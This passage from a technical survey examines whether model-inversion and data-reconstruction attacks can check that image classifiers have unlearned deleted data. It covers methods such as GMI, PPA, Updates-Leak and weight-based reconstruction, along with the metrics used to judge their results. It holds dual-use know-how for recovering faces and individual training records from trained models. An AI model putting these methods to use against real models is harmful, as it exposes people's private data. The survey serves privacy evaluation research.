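where R is a penalty for implausible images and λ its weight. She picks a random w, lets the generator draw an image and has the classifier score it. She then works backwards through both networks to find how each number in w should change. Skyeye adjusts the generator's weights at this point, but here only w changes.

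The two terms correspond to Bayes' rule. The probability of an image given a label is proportional to P(y | x) P(x), and taking minus the logarithm gives −ln P(y | x) − ln P(x). The classifier supplies the first term and the generative prior the second. A network that has forgotten the class can therefore still yield a good picture. If P(y | x) hardly varies from one image to the next, the prior alone determines the result, and a generator trained on faces will produce a clear face. Skyeye's rule, which counts a poor picture as a sign of forgetting, does not work here, so the tester has to check whether the face is the right person's.

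Four methods show how this search developed. All four aim to recover faces from intact classifiers, so their success rates apply to networks that fully retain the class.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) introduced generative model inversion (GMI) in *The Secret Revealer*. They trained a GAN on public images of faces, excluding anyone the target classifier was trained to recognise, and then searched w with the discriminator's realism score as the penalty. They gave the label term 100 times the weight of the realism term. They ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starts and kept the result with the lowest label loss.

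The three target classifiers had each learned to recognise 1,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A separate evaluation classifier checked whether each reconstruction showed the right person. A pixel search scored zero on all three targets, although they assigned its meaningless images to the right people. Generative model inversion (GMI) scored between 28% and 46%. A generator that produced realistic faces without using the target classifier scored zero, so the identities must have come from the target classifier.

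GMI's generator depends partly on the target network. While training it, Zhang, Jia and colleagues rewarded it for producing images that differed in the target's hidden features, so that the later search could distinguish between the images. They left this reward out when they wanted to use one generator on several networks.

**KEDMI.** Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, used much more information from the target to train the generator. They ran every public image through the target and recorded the probability it gave each label. The discriminator then had to predict these probabilities as well as tell real images from generated ones, which pushed the generator towards features the target uses. A further term rewarded images that the target classified with high confidence. The search fits a mean and a spread for w, so a single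 run yields a range of images of the same class.

The digit experiment of Chen and colleagues is the closest of these to a class deletion test. The target had learned only the digits 0 to 4, and the generator's training images showed only 5 to 9. When they requested a 0, GMI tended to generate a 6, which the target classified as a 0, whereas KEDMI generated an actual 0. Across all five digits, the evaluation classifier recognised the requested digit in 8% of GMI's images and 68% of KEDMI's. This is good evidence that a classifier can supply the shape of a class missing from the generator's data, though the discriminator in Skyeye may prevent this.

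Chen and colleagues' experiment also shows how easily a weaker search can miss a class that the network fully retains. Zhang, Jia and colleagues had reported 80% for GMI on MNIST, with the two halves of the digits swapped and extra public images made by blending existing ones. Changing the prior was apparently enough to make the search fail. Drawing a 6 for a 0 should be rarer in a deletion test, because an unlearned classifier usually has a label for every retained digit, whereas the target in this experiment had no label for "6".

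**PLG-MI.** In *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023), Yuan, Chen and colleagues picked, for each label, the 30 public images to which the target classifier gave the highest confidence, and treated these as examples of the class. They trained a conditional generator on them, with a loss that combined the discriminator's output and the target classifier's. The classifier term makes the method similar to Skyeye, but PLG-MI also searches over w after training.

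They also replaced −ln P with a max-margin loss, which is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the requested one. The derivative of −ln P with respect to the requested label's score is P − 1. When the probability P reaches 0.99, this derivative is only −0.01, so the search nearly stops even if the picture is still poor. The corresponding derivative of the max-margin loss stays at −1, so the search can keep raising the requested label's score.

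The max-margin loss would also help in a deletion test if a provider had only hidden a class. Suppose the provider subtracts 20 from the score for "3" on every image. The probability of "3" becomes negligible everywhere, so the class would seem to be gone in a test of confidence. But the subtraction adds the same constant to the max-margin loss of every image, so the image with the lowest loss stays the same and the search could still find a 3. The loss wouldn't help if the provider had removed the output for "3" altogether, and real unlearning methods change far more than one constant.

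The selection step ranks public images without a minimum score, so it yields 30 supposed 3s even when the class really is gone, as in a retrained model. The generator then learns to draw whatever these images show. If the public data contain real 3s that happen to rank near the top, it will draw convincing 3s even though the network never learned that class.

**PPA.** In *Plug & Play Attacks* (2022), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues used a ready-made StyleGAN2, a high-quality image generator, without adapting it to the target. For each person, they drew 2,000 random inputs, kept the 200 whose images scored highest on the target, and optimised these. At every step they randomly cropped the image before passing it to the target, so that a pattern that works only in one exact position would not succeed. Finally, they cropped each candidate at random 100 times and kept the 50 images whose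 scores stayed highest across the crops.

PPA uses neither the penalty R nor a discriminator. When Struppek and colleagues added a discriminator loss, the share of correctly identified faces fell from 93.95% to 79.43% because the loss pulled the images towards the generator's own training data. PPA, unlike Skyeye, can work without a discriminator because StyleGAN2 generates a face from almost any input.

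The table compares the four methods by the share of reconstructions that an evaluation classifier assigned to the right person. The first two columns of results come from Yuan and colleagues, who attacked one type of network trained on CelebA. The last column comes from Struppek and colleagues, who attacked a different type trained on FaceScrub.

| Method | What the generator takes from the target | Public images from CelebA | Public images from FaceScrub | Public images from FFHQ |
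|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | Differences in hidden features | 21% | 2% | 13% |
| KEDMI | Probabilities for every public image | 63% | 5% | 6% |
| PLG-MI | Example images for each label, and a training loss | 97% | 55% | not tested |
| PPA | Nothing | not tested | not tested | 88% |

The older methods nearly fail when the public faces come from a different collection, which is usually the case for a tester. PPA does better. With a generator trained on faces from works of art, it identified 73% to 80% of the people in FaceScrub, but only 31% to 40% of those in CelebA.

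A fixed generator lets the tester run the same search on the original, unlearned and retrained models, so any systematic difference in the results comes from the classifiers. For testing deletion, this matters more than a few points of accuracy. KEDMI and PLG-MI require a new generator for each classifier, and GAN training varies from run to run. Reusing one classifier's generator on another would be worse. Yuan and colleagues trained a generator with the help of one network and used it to attack another that had learned the same people. They reached 81% accuracy, against 68% with a generator trained for the second network itself. A generator trained with the help of the original model could similarly carry information about the deleted class into a test of the unlearned model.

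PPA remains the standard attack on high-resolution classifiers, but its published settings are not the strongest. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, replaced its loss with −ln P or a close variant and raised the learning rate tenfold. On FaceScrub, the success rate rose for every network in the study, by factors between 1.16 and 6.59. It rose from 10.5% to 69.2% for one network trained with a defence against inversion, and from 82.3% to 96.9% for an undefended one. Struppek and colleagues had found −ln P much worse than their own loss, so the best loss evidently depends on the other settings. Unlearning also changes the derivatives that the search follows. A tester who runs PPA only with its default settings may well mistake the failure of a badly tuned search for a successful deletion.

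### Generators trained without any real images

All four methods need public images, and these can bring in the deleted class from outside. Data-free distillation, the technique used in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, avoids this. The existing classifier is called the teacher, and the network that learns from its answers on generated images is the student. In a common version, the generator looks for images on which teacher and student disagree. If T_k and S_k are their probabilities for label k, it maximises

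Σ_k T_k ln(T_k / S_k).

Chundawat and colleagues (2023) turned this into an unlearning method, Gated Knowledge Transfer, for providers who no longer have any training data. The original model acts as the teacher, and the student becomes the unlearned model. A filter discards any generated image for which the teacher gives the deleted class a probability of 0.01 or more, before the image reaches the student. *Jellyfish* (2026) describes a second method from the same work that generates noise images instead. Some of these cause forgetting by raising the network's error on the deleted class, and others repair the damage by keeping its error on the retained classes low.

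The filter has a side effect that is relevant to testing. In *Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used this method to delete the 7s from an SVHN classifier and found that the generator produced more and more images that the teacher labelled "7". The student never receives a 7, so its probability for that label stays low. If the teacher gives an image a probability of 0.9 for "7" and the student gives it 0.001, that label contributes 0.9 × ln 900, or about 6.1, to the sum. An image on which the two agree contributes nothing. The generator therefore moves towards the class that the teacher recognises and the student doesn't.

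Zhang, Shen and colleagues consider this drift wasteful because the filter discards the resulting images, so they reverse the sign of the deleted class's term to stop it. A tester would want the drift, and could encourage it by using the suspect network as the teacher and a network that never saw the class as the student, then examining the images the generator produces. Since the process would use no real images, their content could come only from the two networks. A person might still be unable to recognise anything in them, as is often the case with images from data-free generators.

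However, the drift depends on the teacher still using the label. Their teacher is the original model, which recognises 7s as well as ever. Suppose the teacher is instead a suspect network, altered so that it never gives "7" a probability above 0.001. Even if the student's probability were a thousand times smaller, the label would contribute only 0.001 × ln 1,000, or about 0.007. Training would barely push the generator towards 7s, whatever remains in the hidden features.

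Zhang, Shen and colleagues also tried a weaker filter that removed only images whose most probable label was the deleted class. The student still learned to recognise some real examples of that class. They conclude that generated images don't belong cleanly to one class, so an image labelled "2" can carry information about 7s. A student trained on a suspect network's answers could therefore pick up traces of a suppressed class even if none of the generated images showed it, so the tester would have to examine the student to find them.

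### When the network that must forget draws pictures itself

When a provider has to remove a subject from an image generator, the tester needs no second network. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. With a deterministic version of these steps, a tester can run the process backwards from a picture of the deleted subject to the noise that should produce it, and then forwards again. Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, using pictures generated by the original Stable Diffusion. A model altered with one unlearning method, ESD, reproduced the forbidden content, while the result from a model altered with another, MACE, differed more from the original. They interpret faithful regeneration as a sign that the subject is only hidden. But the tester computes the starting noise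 from the picture itself, so the noise may carry much of the picture's content into the model. If a model regenerated pictures of subjects absent from its training data equally well, a good copy would show only that it can reconstruct images in general. Whether models can do this seems to be an open question. Pictures generated by the original model are a poor test, because a model of this kind is already known to be able to produce them.

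## Recovering individual deleted records

The writer who withdrew her fifty 3s would need an image with peculiarities of her own handwriting, such as an odd loop, to show that the network still retains them. Searching the unlearned model for an image of the label "3" is unlikely to produce one.

The search rewards a picture for a high score, not for matching a particular training record, so nothing pushes it to produce those details. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, first tried this kind of search on a network trained on 20 points in a plane. It found only the seven points that happened to lie at a local maximum or minimum of the network's output. On networks trained on digits and small photographs, it found only noisy or blurry pictures of the class.

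A tester needs more information than the probability of one label to recover a single record. Researchers have used either the change between an earlier and a later version of a model or the complete weights of one model.

### Comparing outputs before and after an update

Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Updates-Leak*, studied what happens when a provider updates a classifier with new data. Their attacker sees only the classifier's output probabilities. She sends the same 100 images to the old and new versions and, with ten labels, gets 1,000 probabilities from each. She then subtracts one list from the other, and the 1,000 differences depend on the added data.

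To learn how to turn such a list into an image, she first trains a shadow model, her own imitation of the classifier, on similar data. She then makes 10,000 copies of the shadow model and updates each with a different new image. This gives her 10,000 lists of differences, each paired with the image that produced it. She uses these pairs to train an encoder, which compresses the 1,000 numbers in a list to 64, and a decoder, which draws an image from the 64.

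Salem and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 updated versions of the real target. When they trained the decoder to predict the new image's label, it was right 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68% on MNIST, compared with about 10% for guessing. When they trained it to reconstruct the image, its mean squared error was 2.1 times lower on CIFAR-10 and about 1.2 times lower on MNIST than that of a random image with the same label.

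The second result is weaker than it looks. If x and x′ are two independent images from a class whose average image is μ, then

E‖x − x′‖² = 2 E‖x − μ‖².

An attacker who knew only the label and always guessed the average image would therefore beat the random images by a factor of 2. The attack does only slightly better than this on CIFAR-10 and worse on MNIST, perhaps partly because it often gets the digit wrong. The reconstructed images are better evidence than these numbers, since in a random selection from MNIST the digits resemble the originals in rotation and shape.

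For updates with 100 new images, Salem and colleagues replaced the decoder with a generator, the Conditional Best of Many GAN (CBM-GAN). It takes the 64 numbers together with random noise, so that one update can yield many different images. With the signs arranged so that lower is better, its loss is

L = Σₓ min ‖x̂ − x‖² − Σ ln D(x̂),

where x runs over the images in the update, x̂ over the generated ones, and D is the discriminator's probability that an image is real. In the first term, only the generated image closest to each real one counts. The generator is free to choose which noise produces which image, but it pays a penalty for every real image that it leaves without a good match. This discourages it from drawing the same few pictures again and again, a common failure of GANs. After training, the attacker generates 20,000 images, sorts them into 100 clusters and keeps the most central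 image of each.

Salem and colleagues then paired the 100 reconstructions with the 100 originals to minimize the total error. The attack beat the average image of the right class by 60.1% on CIFAR-10, but by only 5.5% on MNIST. This comparison favors the attack, because only the reconstructions were paired to minimize error. A fairer comparison used 100 typical images from the attacker's own collection, chosen without access to the target and paired in the same way. The attack improved on these by 20% to 25%. The outputs evidently leak something about the new images, but much of the resemblance comes from the attacker's knowledge of what such images look like.

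To use this method on a deletion, a tester would need to know the provider's unlearning method and simulate it thousands of times. She would also need a good collection of similar data. *Updates-Leak* covers only additions, of at most 100 images.

*Conditional Matching GAN Guided Reconstruction Attack in Machine Unlearning* (2024) applies a similar idea to deletion. The attack uses the original and unlearned models but not the victim's dataset, and its GAN's loss also includes a reconstruction term. It recovers labels with high accuracy and images with good quality on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. These datasets are convenient for such an attack because, as the 5.5% margin on MNIST suggests, an average digit is already close to most digits. A good-looking reconstruction may therefore depend little on the particular record.

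### Turning a change in weights back into an image

*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considered an attacker who has the weights of both models, such as a company that hosts a classifier for its developer. This attacker doesn't need shadow models, similar data or knowledge of the unlearning method.

The attack relies on how training changes the weights θ. Each step is

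θ ← θ − α ∇L,

where L is the loss on the current examples, ∇L is its gradient (the list of its derivatives with respect to every weight) and α is the step size. Suppose the provider deletes one image by taking a single step that reverses its contribution. The difference between the two models is then proportional to the gradient for that image. Such a gradient can reveal a great deal. If the first layer is fully connected, for example, the derivative for each of its weights is one pixel's brightness multiplied by an error signal, so the gradient contains scaled copies of the image.

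Let Δ be the difference in weights, with its sign chosen to match the gradient. The attacker starts from a random image x and adjusts its pixels to minimise

−cos(∇L(x), Δ) + β TV(x).

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, so the attacker doesn't need to know the step size. TV(x) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and β is its weight. This term discourages noise. The attack doesn't use a generator, although a tester could search through a generator's outputs here too.

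Hu and colleagues trained networks on 80% of the training images, fine-tuned them on the other 20% and then deleted one of the fine-tuning images. After approximate unlearning with a single gradient step, the attack recovered recognisable objects from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, which has somewhat larger photographs. After exact retraining, it did not recover the deleted images clearly. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of training, since two training runs differ for many reasons besides the missing image. The attack also became harder when more images were deleted at once. Hu and colleagues show five readable reconstructions that they selected from a deletion of 128 images.

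These results don't show that the approximate method left the image in the network while retraining removed it. The attack works on the single gradient step because that step changes the weights in almost exactly the direction of the deleted image's gradient. It would work just as well if the step removed every trace of the image.

If a dishonest provider ignores the deletion request and returns the original model, Δ is zero and there is nothing to reconstruct, although the network retains everything. A successful reconstruction from Δ is therefore, if anything, a sign that the provider did act on that record. But a poor reconstruction does not show that the record is gone. As a defence, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on 100 additional images. This training was not aimed at removing the deleted image, yet the reconstructions degraded to the level the researchers regard as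 blurred, and the model's accuracy rose by 17%.

*DRAUN* (Lamri, Alam and colleagues, 2026) extends such attacks to federated learning, where a malicious server tries to reconstruct the deleted data from the updates that carry out the unlearning.

### Why exact deletion leaks as well

Suppose a firm publishes the total salary of ten employees. One of them withdraws her data, and the firm publishes a new total for the other nine. The new total contains nothing about her, but anyone who kept the old total can subtract the new one from it to get her exact salary.

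Some classifiers behave in much the same way. Take a linear classifier fitted by ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large weights. Let φ be the list of features of the deleted record, t its correct output and W the original weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the change after exact deletion, which for a single record is

W′ − W = A′⁻¹ φ (φᵀW − tᵀ).

Here A′ is a matrix that depends only on the retained data and the penalty, and the bracket is the original model's error on the record. The new weights W′ are exactly those that retraining would give, yet the change in weights is the deleted record's features, transformed by A′⁻¹ and scaled by the error. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports nearly perfect reconstructions of records deleted from linear regression models, and high-quality ones for linear models that use features from another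 network.

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one, so deleting a record means removing it from the store. The classifier's answers can then change for inputs whose closest example was the deleted record. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) shows that an attacker who can query the classifier before and after the deletion can sometimes recover the deleted record completely.

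Deep networks leak too, though less. For each label, Hu and colleagues made ten images that the original model classified with near certainty, then checked which label lost the most confidence after a deletion. With a network fine-tuned on 512 images, this identified the deleted class in nine out of ten cases after exact retraining and in all ten after approximate unlearning. When they deleted only about five images of a class, it succeeded in three cases after exact retraining and nine after approximate unlearning. They could also recover some pictures after exact retraining if the training set was tiny. With eight training images, a few recovered objects were recognisable, including a deer. The average squared error was 0.233 after exact retraining and 0.246 after approximate unlearning, so by this measure exact retraining leaked at least as much.

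Bhattacharjee and colleagues report the clearest measurements, given as an AUC (area under the curve). The attack scores every candidate record, and the attacker flags those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the deleted records but also flags more of the others. The curve plots the share of deleted records flagged against the share of other records flagged, and the area under it equals the probability that a random deleted record scores higher than a random other record.

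Bhattacharjee and colleagues fitted 256 ridge classifiers, each on a random half of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using features from a pretrained network. They made the classifiers overfit so that there would be information to leak. After exact deletions, they scored each of the 5,000 images by how much the classifier's squared error on it had changed.

| Records deleted together | AUC with both models | Deleted records caught when flagging 0.1% of the others |
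|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9998 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 0.997 | 61.5% |
| 50 | 0.987 | 27.8% |
| 250 | 0.953 | 10.7% |

An AUC of 0.9998 means that, on average, about one of the 4,999 other images ranks above the deleted one. An attacker who accepts wrongly flagging about five images as deleted correctly identifies about 27 of 250 deleted images.

A strong membership attack with access to only the new model scored 0.501 on the batches of 250, the same as on models retrained from scratch. It had scored 0.813 on the original models.

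This attacker already holds the candidate records and only has to pick out the right ones, which is easier than generating them from scratch. The classifiers were also small, linear and overfitted, and when they returned only labels instead of scores, the AUC fell to about 0.50 on CIFAR-10. The AUC of 0.9998 therefore doesn't indicate how much an ordinary deep network would leak. But because the unlearning here was exact, this one case is enough to show that a successful attack on the pair doesn't imply incomplete unlearning.

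Newer attacks must also keep the original model out of the reconstruction. *ReTrace* uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to steer a generator towards deleted data, including individual records. The traces that unlearning leaves serve as the reward. A recovered record counts against the unlearning method only if the reward comes from the unlearned model alone.

Exact deletion can also expose data from people who never requested deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for certain tasks, an attacker who controls a very small number of records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by requesting that those records be deleted. The attack works even when the provider's deletions match perfect retraining. A provider who releases every version of the model so that users can check their deletions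 may therefore expose the retained data.

### Finding training records in one model's weights

The method of Haim and colleagues needs only the weights of a single model. It exploits a theorem about where training ends up. Consider a network Φ that sorts images into two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, according to the sign of its output. If training continues long enough after the network classifies every example correctly, then under certain conditions the direction of its weights approaches a solution of

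θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

The gradient ∇Φ describes how the output for training image xᵢ changes with each weight. Under the stationarity condition, the trained weights are a weighted sum of the training images' gradients. The multiplier λᵢ is zero except for images on the margin, which the network classifies least confidently.

To recover the images, the tester treats them as unknowns. She starts with random images and multipliers and adjusts both to minimise

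‖θ − Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖²,

with penalties for negative multipliers and for pixel values outside the allowed range. She doesn't have to know how many training images there were, as long as she starts with at least twice as many candidates. The surplus ones can end up as duplicates or with multipliers of zero.

Recovering training images from a network's weights can work because a large network gives more equations than there are unknown pixels. The digit network of Haim and colleagues has about 1.8 million weights, each giving one equation, and its 500 training images have 392,000 pixels in total. The method would not work for a plain linear classifier, because the gradient for each image is the image itself. The classifier's 784 weights are therefore a single weighted sum of the training images, and countless other sets of images have the same sum.

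The method recovered all 20 points in the plane, whereas the search for extreme outputs had found seven. Haim and colleagues then trained networks on 500 MNIST digits, labelled odd or even, and on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, labelled animal or vehicle. For each network, they ran the reconstruction 100 times with different settings, which produced 100,000 candidate images, and looked for those closest to a training image. Dozens were slightly noisy copies of training images.

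The method has severe restrictions, however. The theorem covers only networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. This excludes most uses of bias terms and the shortcut connections of ResNet-18, though the method worked on one network with biases in every hidden layer. Haim and colleagues trained for a million passes over the data, starting from very small weights in the first layer. They found convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, too difficult and left them for later work. Reconstruction also got harder as the training set grew. Others have since relaxed some of these conditions. However, *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) describes one extension, by Loo and colleagues, that also needs the network's weights from before training, which a provider may not have kept.

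If the deleted image was not on the margin, its multiplier is zero, so original weights that satisfy the stationarity condition for all the data also satisfy it for the retained data. In this idealised setting, the provider might have nothing to remove from the weights, and the restriction to images on the margin means the tester could not find the image before or after the deletion.

### Checking a deletion with recovered records

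Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, turned this reconstruction into a test called UnlearnGuard. A trusted third party gets the weights from the provider and recovers as many training images as possible, once before the deletion and once after. A record counts as present if at least one recovered image has a structural similarity (SSIM) to it well above a threshold. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of two images, and is 1 if the images are identical. The test reports that the provider carried out the unlearning if the record is present before the deletion and absent afterwards, and that it did not if the record is present both times.

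UnlearnGuard uses both models but reconstructs images from each set of weights separately. It therefore recovers images from the unlearned model without using the original, which avoids the weakness of attacks on the difference between the two models. The tester only has to start the second reconstruction from fresh random images, not from the results of the first.

The rule is inconclusive for a record that the method can't recover even from the original model. Such records are probably common, because the method can recover only records on the margin. Xu and colleagues therefore add a second stage, which slightly changes each recovered image to strengthen the network's output for it. On MNIST, about 255 training images then had a recovered counterpart with an SSIM above 0.15, which they consider high enough for the picture to still partly show the original. Haim and colleagues give 0.4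 as an example of a good reconstruction. At 0.15, a 3 in someone else's handwriting might well be mistaken for the deleted 3.

Xu and colleagues tested UnlearnGuard on individual records, using retraining as the unlearning method. Before the deletion, it recovered images similar to both the deleted and the retained records. Afterwards, the similarity fell sharply for the deleted records but stayed high for the retained ones. The retained records serve as a control because they show that the reconstruction still worked on the retrained network. A heuristic unlearning method might leave weights that no longer satisfy the stationarity condition for any data, in which case the reconstruction would recover neither the deleted nor the retained records.

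UnlearnGuard also recovered images after a heuristic method, fine-tuning on images of a deleted MNIST class with random wrong labels. It recovered more images that closely resembled the deleted ones after this treatment than before. The pixel search of Graves and colleagues had almost immediately stopped producing useful images after the same kind of unlearning. These results are compatible because fine-tuning on wrong labels shows the network the deleted images again, and an image can leave a trace in the weights whatever its label. The pixel search fails because it relies on the label, which no longer leads to the images.

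Xu and colleagues' experiment is some of the better evidence that reconstruction can detect data that a simpler check misses, but it concerns a whole class. They kept the recovered images that the original model assigned to the deleted class and compared each with the most similar original. Because the class contains many originals, even a generic digit may closely match one of them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the network retained the class than that it retained particular images.

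### Whether the recovered records are the only possible ones

Haim and colleagues acknowledge that their equations are not guaranteed to have a unique solution, and that it is not entirely clear why their method arrives at real training images. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) proves that without prior knowledge about the data, the reconstruction loss has infinitely many equally good minima. The proof builds new sets of images by merging and splitting the points of a known solution.

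Splitting is easy to follow in a network with one hidden layer, whose units each output zero unless their input is positive. As long as the same units stay active, the gradient changes in proportion to any change in the image. For a small change u, it follows that

λ ∇Φ(x) = (λ/2) ∇Φ(x + u) + (λ/2) ∇Φ(x − u).

The tester can thus replace one training image with two altered copies, each with half the multiplier, without changing the sum. If she chooses a u that doesn't affect the network's output, both copies also lie on the margin, so knowing the margin wouldn't help her tell them from the original.

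Prior knowledge rules out some of these alternatives. For example, if the tester knows that no pixel can be darker than black, she can reject every split that changes a black pixel, because that pixel would be darker than black in one of the two copies. How much prior knowledge is enough in general is unsettled, and *Data Reconstruction* (2026) still describes the theory behind the method as incomplete.

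In a deletion test, the lack of uniqueness weakens a negative result more than a positive one. If the deleted record is absent from the reconstructions, the search may have found a different set of images that fits the weights equally well. Coincidence is a much less likely explanation for a reconstruction that shows the odd loop of one writer's 3, provided that the tester did not introduce the loop through the starting images or the prior. Even then, merging could cause a false positive, since a blend of two retained 3s might resemble the deleted one.

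## Deciding whether a reconstruction resembles the deleted data

A tester can check whether a blend of two retained 3s resembles the deleted one by showing the pictures to people, measuring the distance between them with a formula, or giving them to another neural network. These methods often give different results for the same picture, so the choice of method can decide the result of the test.

### Asking people

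Wang and colleagues judged Skyeye's pictures by eye. Human judgment is the natural standard, because a picture exposes little about a deleted person's appearance if nobody can recognise her in it. But viewers who know that the tester requested the digit 3 will more readily see one in a smudge.

In *GAMIN*, Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther (2019) reconstructed digits from five intact MNIST classifiers by attacking them through a surrogate, a network that learns to imitate a classifier from its outputs. They then asked 13 people to guess which digit each reconstruction showed. For the most complex classifier, the surrogate classified nearly every generated image as the requested digit, but people guessed right only 20.7% of the time. For the simplest one, they guessed right 55.3% of the time. Recognition also varied greatly by digit. With one small network, all 13 people recognised the 3, but only two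 recognised the 1 and only one recognised the 9. A tester relying on this attack would probably have concluded that the network had forgotten the 9s.

Human judgement is slow, and people disagree. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) therefore gave each picture to five annotators and took the majority answer. For faces, the annotators saw an original beside a reconstruction and decided whether both showed the same person. Some pairs were deliberately mismatched to guard against bias in the answers.

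### Measuring distance

The simplest formula is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the same error on a logarithmic scale. Like SSIM, both compare the images position by position. A reconstruction that reproduces the writer's 3 perfectly but two pixels too far left can therefore have a larger error than a grey blur in the right place.

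Sun and colleagues compared such measures with their annotators' answers. For each of five datasets, they attacked 14 classifiers and ranked them by how much the reconstructions revealed, first according to people and then according to each measure. They report the agreement as Kendall's τ, the share of classifier pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On CIFAR-100, τ was 0.47 for PSNR and 0.29 for SSIM. A τ of 0.29 means that SSIM orders about 65% of the pairs as people do, compared with 50% by chance. SemSim, a network they trained on the annotators' answers, did better, with a τ between 0.59 and 0.71 on datasets it had not trained on.

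A tester can also compare hidden features instead of pixels. If f(x) is the list of features that some network computes for image x, the distance from a reconstruction x̂ to the nearest real record is

minᵢ ‖f(x̂) − f(xᵢ)‖.

This tolerates small shifts, but the result depends on the network that supplies f. Chen and colleagues took the features from the same classifier that scored their reconstructions, so its mistakes could affect both measures. For high-resolution faces, *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) uses FaceNet, a separate face recognition network.

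Images with nearly identical features can look different. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), people could not recognise images optimised to match a real image in the late layers of one network. Matching several networks at once made the images more recognisable, which is a good reason to measure the distance between a reconstruction and the deleted data in more than one feature space.

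Even a poor reconstruction has a nearest training record, and a realistic image may not be close to any real one. *Training Data Reconstruction* (2024) shows five natural-looking reconstructions, four of which ranked among the ten closest to real training images. The fifth looked about as realistic but did not make the top 50, and an attacker without the training data could not have identified it. When the search started from unseen images of the same kind, most results reflected those images rather than the training data.

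FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares whole sets of pictures. It computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of each set's features in a standard image network, and then

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. A lower value means that the two sets look more alike overall. A generator that draws a thousand convincing strangers can score well, so FID measures realism and says little about identity. On faces, its τ with people's rankings was only 0.10.

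Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found a case where reconstructions became more realistic but less like the training images. They ran PLG-MI on networks trained on six different amounts of data, from 1,000 to 20,000 CelebA images. The FID improved from 128 for the smallest training set to 85 for the largest. For each of 1,000 training images, they showed GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, the original and six reconstructions, one for each size of training set, and asked which reconstruction was most similar. It chose the one from the smallest set 325 times and the one from the largest set 68 times. GPT-4o had to choose one even if none was a good likeness, so its answers rank the reconstructions but don't establish that any of them succeeded.

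### Using a second classifier

Researchers who study model inversion usually judge reconstructions with an evaluation classifier, a second network trained on the same private data as the target. Zhang, Jia and colleagues introduced this classifier, and it is used to calculate the success rates of GMI, KEDMI, PLG-MI and PPA. Chen and colleagues call it a proxy for a human observer, so they want it to be accurate and different from the target.

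There is some evidence that a classifier can substitute for human judges. In a preliminary check by Sun and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a classifier with 82% accuracy ranked the attacked networks much as people did (τ = 0.70), while one with 65% accuracy agreed with them less (τ = 0.50). But their attack recovers an image from a gradient rather than searching for one that scores highly under a label. Wen and colleagues ran such a search over pixels and got pictures that resembled random noise, yet an evaluation classifier accepted them with a confidence above 0.9.

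Pictures of this sort are called Type I adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) introduced the term for inputs such as a face that an attacker has changed greatly but that a network still recognises as the same person. In the more familiar Type II examples, a change too small to notice makes the network give a different answer. The names come from statistics, where a Type I error is a false positive. If f is the network's answer, h a human viewer's answer and x a real picture of the target, a Type I example x′ satisfies

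f(x′) = f(x) and h(x′) ≠ h(x).

Inversion easily produces pictures that score highly without resembling the deleted data, because the search rewards only the score. With a pretrained generator, the result can be a clear face of the wrong person. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) discusses a likely mechanism, non-robust features. These are patterns that help a network classify new images correctly but that people cannot perceive and small changes can destroy. Two networks that learn the same task from the same data may rely on some of the same patterns, so a picture that misleads the target can also mislead the evaluation classifier.

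### How often the evaluation classifier is wrong

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that false positives in model inversion are mathematically equivalent to Type I adversarial examples. Their experiment is more informative than this argument, which is close to a restatement because any picture that the network accepts and people reject fits the definition, whatever the reason.

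They attacked two face classifiers and kept only the reconstructions that did not show the target person, apparently as judged by their proposed language-model judge. They then took the same number of photographs of strangers from the FFHQ collection and gave each a random name from the private data. The table gives the share that the evaluation classifier accepted as the named person.

| Attack and private data | Evaluation classifier | Failed reconstructions accepted | Photographs of strangers accepted |
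|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | Inception-v3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| PPA, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | FaceNet112 | 97.55% | 0.00% |

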